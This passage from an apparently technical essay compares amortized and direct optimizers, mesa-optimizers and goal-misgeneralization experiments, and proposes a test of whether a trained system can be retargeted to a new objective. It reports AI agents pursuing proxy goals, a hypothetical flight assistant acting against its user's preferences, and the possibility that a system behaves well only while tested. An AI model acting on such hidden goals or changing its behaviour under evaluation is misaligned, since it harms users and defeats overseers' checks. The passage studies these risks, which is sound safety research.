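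A more direct test would keep the names, starting state and goal fixed, ask for either any valid plan or the shortest one, and vary the token limit. If the model uses the stated criterion as it plans, more reasoning should shorten its plans when the prompt asks for the shortest one. If it relies on a familiar method, more reasoning may only help it apply that method more reliably. The token limit controls only the written reasoning, so the model could still do some of its planning in its hidden activations.

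## What the gap says about the goals of a trained system

The Sokoban network forms plans, but its goal is harder to identify. AI safety researchers care about such cases because a trained system might keep pursuing an unwanted goal after its circumstances or instructions change. The amortization gap depends on which objective a researcher chooses, so learning about the system's own goal, if it has one, requires comparing its scores under several objectives.

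### Direct and amortized optimizers

*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (Millidge, 2022) uses amortization to classify whole AI systems. A *direct optimizer* handles each new situation by comparing candidate solutions under an explicit objective, as a chess program does with tree search. An *amortized optimizer* learns a function from situations to solutions and applies it. Millidge counts ordinary policies and value networks as amortized because they use rewards only to update their weights during training. These are fully amortized models in Amos's terms, while semi-amortized models fall between Millidge's two classes.

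Millidge argues that direct and amortized optimizers use extra computation differently. A direct optimizer searches more candidates and, with unlimited computation, would find the best solution. An amortized optimizer would instead learn the exact distribution of solutions implied by its training data. If someone asked a language model for a textbook from 2100 that solves an open problem, then by Millidge's argument a better-trained model would only imitate today's speculation about the problem more closely, because the training data contain no such book.

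With enough computation, a direct optimizer can behave in ways that have nothing in common with its past behavior. An amortized optimizer is limited by how well its network generalizes, so Millidge expects its behavior to stay close to what it learned in training.

The chess results fit the claim about computation fairly well, since Braun's network improved more with ten times more search than Ruoss and colleagues' network did when its size was doubled. But the claim about direct optimizers assumes that they score candidates accurately. More search did not reliably help MuZero, which relies on learned values and a learned model.

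### Mesa-optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) had already drawn a similar distinction. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well under an objective explicitly represented inside the system. Because the definition depends on how a system works rather than what it achieves, a bottle cap is not an optimizer even though it keeps water in a bottle. The person who designed the cap did the optimizing.

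When training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues call the network a *mesa-optimizer* and its objective a *mesa-objective*. Programmers choose the training objective but not the mesa-objective, which only has to produce good results on the training problems.

The two classifications agree about a network that has merely learned good responses, which is amortized and not a mesa-optimizer. They differ about systems that search:

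| System | Millidge's classification | Mesa-optimizer? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy made of learned responses | Amortized | No |
| Planner with a search written by programmers | Direct | No, because training did not produce the search |
| Learned optimizer such as VeLO | Mixed: a learned rule applied to current gradients | No, because optimizing was its assigned task |
| Network that learned to search internally | Amortized from outside, direct inside | Yes |

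The last row matters most for safety. Millidge's terms can describe either how engineers obtained a network or how it computes its answers, and the term that fits one may not fit the other. Millidge recognizes this and describes a mesa-optimizer as a direct optimizer that arises inside an amortized one.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that varied environments favor mesa-optimizers. Suppose an environment has $N$ kinds of situation, each needing its own policy. Let $P$ be the amount of optimization done in training, measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Let $c(x)$ be the part of $P$ needed to build a network that can do $x$ bits of search when it runs. Training has to divide the rest among all $N$ situations, whereas the network can apply its whole search to the situation at hand. The best amount of search is therefore

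$$x^\star = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{P - c(x)}{N} + x\right].$$

Suppose $P = 10{,}000$ and $c(x) = x^2$. With 10 kinds of situation, the best network does 5 bits of search and gets 997.5 bits per situation from training. With 100 kinds, it does 50 bits of search and gets 75 from training. With 200 or more, all the effort goes into building a searcher. The model assumes that situations share nothing, which is very unfavorable to amortization, because amortization works by exploiting what problems have in common. Hubinger and colleagues call it a toy model, and they expect a penalty on running time to favor heuristics computed in advance over search.

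### Experiments on competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Experiments on goal misgeneralization are the closest tests of the earlier prediction that a network with an objective fixed in its weights will keep pursuing it competently. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained feedforward networks to play CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. They trained the networks for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end.

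When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

In a maze version, the agent learned to go to the upper right corner, where the cheese had always been. In another maze, it learned to reach a yellow line. When the researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Hubinger and colleagues had described a similar ambiguity in a thought experiment about an agent that might learn to seek either doors or red things.

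Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the CoinRun experiment using a network with memory and averaged the results over ten random seeds. Their agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, so it was apparently hitting the coin by accident. Training with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, also reproduced the standard agent's failure. It reports that an agent generalized correctly when it continued learning on levels with moved coins, even though it received no reward information there.

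Shah and colleagues also studied an agent that had to visit colored spheres in the right order. In training, a partner often showed it the order. When they replaced this partner with one that always chose a wrong sphere, the agent followed it and scored far below a random policy. It did so even though its inputs included its past rewards, which were evidence of its mistakes. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is an ordinary loss of competence.

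These results support the prediction about competence but complicate the part about the old goal. The levels changed while the reward for reaching the coin stayed the same, so this is an instance shift. In the new levels, the agent pursued a *proxy*, an objective that had favored the same behavior as the reward during training but no longer did. A researcher who assumes that the weights contain the training objective can therefore be wrong even when that objective hasn't changed.

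Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, show how little a small training gap rules out. Suppose total rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the proxy leads to worse behavior than the true goal in a fraction $\alpha$ of training levels. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most 1 on each of these levels and nothing on the rest, so

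$$\text{average training regret} \le \alpha.$$

If the proxy and the true goal conflict in a fraction $\beta$ of levels after training, and the policy loses more than $C$ on each, its average regret is more than $\beta C$. With $\alpha = 0.01$, $\beta = 1$ and $C = 0.5$, regret is at most 0.01 in training but above 0.5 afterwards. A policy that pursues the true goal but makes small mistakes could have the same training regret and still lose only 0.01 in the new levels. The result proves that misgeneralization is possible, but it doesn't show that training will produce it.

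In experiments with three grid worlds, agents trained in the ordinary way misgeneralized until about 10% of training levels separated the true goal from the proxy in two of the games, and about 1% in the third. Other training methods seek out levels where the agent's regret is high. The most advanced of those tested prevented misgeneralization even when only one training level in 100,000 separated the goals. But it had an unusual advantage, because a graph algorithm supplied the best possible score on every level. When regret was estimated from the agent's own past scores instead, the same method did worse than ordinary training in the most complex game.

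Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested what remains of an agent's goal after it is retrained on another. Their main analysis covers 108 agents that learned to reach an object of a particular color and shape in 8-by-8 mazes. Most were then trained with another object. The researchers then offered every agent 276 pairs of objects. A single score per object predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often, with 89.73% accuracy on pairs left out of the fit. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences in situations their training had not covered.

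After the second stage of training, the agents were still drawn to features of the first goal, even when the second goal lacked them. This is good evidence that old goals can persist, although retraining a network differs from giving it a new objective at run time. Shape usually influenced these agents more than color, whereas Langosco and colleagues' maze agent favored color. The proxy a network learns evidently depends on details that don't show up in its training score.

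### Why behavior does not reveal the mechanism

An agent that runs past a coin might be searching for the best route to the wall, or it might have learned to move right and jump over obstacles without representing a destination. Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization, and Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization does not require the system to represent a goal.

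For any finite set of situations, a table can store the answer that a search would give in each. The table and the search then behave identically in those situations, so scores on them can't distinguish the two. On a 20-by-20 grid, a table needs 400 entries for one destination and 160,000 for every destination. If a network succeeds with many new destinations, it is less likely to be using a plain table, but it can still compress the table by learning patterns, which doesn't require search.

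Langosco and colleagues also tried a formal measure of goal-directedness, which compares how well two explanations predict a path. One is that an agent is seeking some location, and the other is that a device is reacting to nearby cells. The measure gave the agent explanation over 99% probability for paths that headed to the wrong place and about 7% for paths that mostly wandered. But the researchers generated these paths with simple scripts, and a script that replayed stored copies of them would have received the same scores.

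Shah and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which a direct optimizer pursues a wrong goal. An assistant learns from Alice's past bookings how to weigh a flight's cost, stops and night travel, and then always selects the flight with the highest score. Alice's true weights are $(-1, -5, -3)$, but weights of $(1, -5, 2)$ explain the same bookings. Suppose there are two nonstop flights, one by day at a cost of 3 and one by night at a cost of 9. Alice would score them $-3$ and $-12$, but the assistant scores them 3 and 11 and books the night flight. Its gap is zero under the learned weights, so searching longer would not reduce its regret of 9 under Alice's weights.

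A single agent may not have a single goal. In CoinRun, the value network gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to those values. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the policy went through it in all 114 trials in which the agent reached it, leaving the positions the value network rated highest.

The gap also does not measure preferences between equally good solutions. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids with two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key. The model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. Taking the route with the key adds no regret, so only a comparison of the routes themselves could reveal the preference.

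### A test of retargetability

A more informative test changes the objective and the amount of computation separately. Let $f$ be the old objective and $g$ the new one, both costs to minimize, and let $\hat y_K$ be the system's answer after $K$ units of computation. A convenient score is

$$R_g(K) = \frac{g(\hat y_K; x) - g(y_g^\star; x)}{g(y_{\text{random}}; x) - g(y_g^\star; x)},$$

averaged over many instances. It is 0 if the system matches the best solution, 1 if it does no better than random choice, and above 1 if it does worse. $R_f$ is the same score for the old objective. The test has three steps:

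1. Measure $R_f$ on familiar and unfamiliar instances, including ones that separate $f$ from likely proxies.
2. Supply $g$ without retraining and measure $R_g$. Score the same answers under $f$ as well, to distinguish pursuit of the old goal from a breakdown.
3. Repeat both measurements with more computation, such as extra steps before acting, more search or longer written reasoning.

The best solutions $y_f^\star$ and $y_g^\star$ should come from a solver that starts from scratch on each instance and shares no learned parts with the system. Otherwise, the solver could make the same errors as the system and hide them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' graph algorithm is a good example of such a solver for small mazes.

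The expected results depend on how the system works:

| System | Old objective | New objective, once supplied | Effect of more computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored mapping | Low regret on familiar instances | High regret, with answers that still suit the old objective | Little under either objective |
| Goal-conditioned mapping | Low regret on familiar instances | Low regret near the training objectives, rising farther away | Little under either objective |
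| General search | Low regret, given enough computation | Possibly high at first, if its starting guesses are old | Regret falls toward zero under both |
| Search with a fixed goal | Low regret, given enough computation | High regret | Regret falls under the old objective but not under the new one |

The last row describes the mesa-optimizer that most worries Hubinger and colleagues. If a researcher measured only $R_g$, it would look like a stored mapping. Improvement under the old objective with more computation would indicate internal search, as in the Sokoban experiments. Retargetability and search are therefore separate properties, and the test must use both objectives to distinguish them.

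*Latent learning* (2025) has a suitable set of goals for the test. Its agents navigate mazes containing 20 objects, following a cue that names the target. Training uses 15 objects as targets, and the agent passes the other five many times but never has to find them. Each maze holds out a different five. Adding a solver and varying the computation would turn this into the full test. The solver should have the same information as the agent, which sees only a 5-by-5 window, because comparison with a solver that saw the whole maze could make an excellent agent look poor.

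The test can mislead if the new objective is too close to the old one. Suppose the score is the final distance from the target, the new target is 2 squares from the old one, and random movement ends 20 squares away on average. An agent that always goes to the old target gets $R_g = 0.1$ and looks easy to retarget. Researchers can check for this problem beforehand by using $g$ to score the solver's answers for $f$, which measures the mismatch term directly. A new objective is useful for the test only if this mismatch is large.

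A network may also fail because it cannot take the new goal as input. The chess transformer that played Horde had no input for the rules, so its losses could not show how it would have used them. The flight assistant would also fail if users could not change its three weights, even though changing them would retarget it at once. One way to check for this problem is to express the new goal in a familiar form. Another is to fine-tune the network a little. Shah and colleagues call a system capable of a task if it learns the task much faster than a system starting from scratch. Fine-tuned results need a separate column, because fine-tuning changes the system.

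Hard instances raise regret even for a system that pursues the right goal. In Arghal and colleagues' experiments, the language model chose fewer optimal moves as grids grew larger and walls denser. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference. Evaluators can therefore use these changes to match difficulty between the old and new objectives. If a system fails on large grids under both objectives, the failures show a limit of its ability rather than a preference for the old goal.

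Broad training can also make a learned mapping look like search, so the new goals should require different kinds of solutions from the training goals. The test also assumes that the system isn't changing its behavior because it is being tested. Arghal and colleagues warn that a system with a different internal goal could behave well when doing so helped it achieve that goal. They propose examining internal representations as well as behavior.

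### Objections to the distinction

One objection from readers of Millidge's post is that any task can be phrased as modeling a distribution, so calling a system amortized places no real limit on what it can do. This is mathematically correct. A distribution that gives each solution a probability proportional to $e^{-f(y)/T}$ concentrates on the solution with the lowest $f(y)$ as $T$ approaches zero. At $T = 0.1$, a solution with $f(y) = 0$ is about 22,000 times more likely than one with $f(y) = 1$, so a perfect model of this distribution would be an excellent optimizer of $f$.

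The best answer is that someone still has to supply the training distribution. If the training data come from people, matching them more closely doesn't by itself produce solutions that no person could have found, which was the point of the example of the textbook from 2100. This answer is weaker for systems that generate their own data. As another commenter noted, an agent that explores widely enough in training can encounter the same unwanted solutions that a search would find and learn to produce them. Millidge's limit is therefore convincing for a fixed dataset but much less so for reinforcement learning.

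Another objection comes from Millidge, who thinks a powerful internal search is hard to build in a *feedforward* network, which processes each input once through a fixed series of layers. A commenter replied that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer needs, and that language models imitate goal-directed people well enough to suggest something close to search. But learned heuristics could also produce good imitation, so it is poor evidence of search. The look-ahead in Leela's policy network is better evidence that one pass can follow a line of play. Millidge's argument still holds as a limit on depth, because a network with 15 layers can do at most 15 sequential steps of computation per pass, though each step can handle many possibilities at once. Language models can exceed that limit by writing out their reasoning and reading it back.

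Training on enough objectives might also make an amortized system general. In Hubinger and colleagues' model, diverse tasks favor a network that learns to search, and Millidge accepts that networks generalize well from large, representative datasets. The best defense of the distinction is that training on a broader range of goals can help in two ways. It can put more new goals close to familiar ones, or it can teach the network a procedure that works for unfamiliar goals. These two effects are indistinguishable on new goals from the training range. Outside that range, a network that relies on similarity to familiar goals should fail as the required solutions become less familiar, even with extra computation. If a network passes that test, calling it merely amortized because of how it was trained would be misleading.

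Most planners are hybrids that combine search with learned proposals and values. Millidge expects advanced AI to be a hybrid too, relying mainly on amortization. For these systems, it is more useful to ask which parts use the current objective than to classify the whole system.

A commenter compares two ways to improve a language model's answers using the same reward model, which is trained to predict people's ratings. Reinforcement learning from human feedback adjusts the language model to produce answers that score well. Rejection sampling leaves the language model unchanged, generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If an engineer replaces the reward model after training, rejection sampling immediately selects by the new scores, while the adjusted language model keeps producing answers that suited the old ones. Rejection sampling is still only partly retargetable,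 because it depends on the language model to generate a good answer.

Hybrids also weaken Millidge's claim that a direct optimizer can move arbitrarily far from its past behavior. In a reply to a commenter, Millidge notes that small errors in long plans grow quickly, which is why practical planners replan often. More computation on a plan cannot remove uncertainty about the world.

### Two readings for safety

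Millidge takes a fairly reassuring view of amortized systems. If unsafe actions almost never appear in the training data, a more accurate model of that data should also give them almost no probability. Sudden jumps in ability are less likely, and behavior should stay close to what engineers have already seen. A powerful direct optimizer instead finds whatever scores highest, so its safety depends on whether its objective is right, including in situations its designers never considered.

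The goal misgeneralization experiments support the more worrying view that a system can keep its skills in unfamiliar conditions and use them for the wrong goal. A system that breaks down in those conditions usually does limited damage. In a small example from Shah and colleagues, an agent trained to visit spheres earned a negative reward by skillfully following a bad partner, when doing nothing or moving randomly would usually have earned 0 or 1.

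Both views can be right about the same network, depending on how far a new situation is from training, but that distance is hard to measure. CoinRun's test levels look almost exactly like its training levels, and, as Millidge would predict, the agent kept running to the right as it had in training. Staying close to past behavior is safe only when that behavior still suits the situation.

Millidge also suggests that measurements of how performance improves with scale could predict behavior outside the training data. A commenter doubted this because no one can list all the unfamiliar situations in advance. The error of Howell's network stayed small on taller sine curves but became enormous on faster ones, which gives a concrete reason for the doubt.

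Brown and Young's method offers some hope of predicting the goals themselves. It simulates how a few hidden variables, representing an agent's attraction to different features, would change during training. It predicted agents' choices between unfamiliar objects with good accuracy, and it also worked for kinds of training sequence that were not used to fit it. The tests used small mazes with a handful of colors and shapes, and it is unclear how anyone would choose the right features for a language model. But the method predicts behavior from the whole training history, including goals that training later replaced, and the final amortization gap contains no record of those goals.
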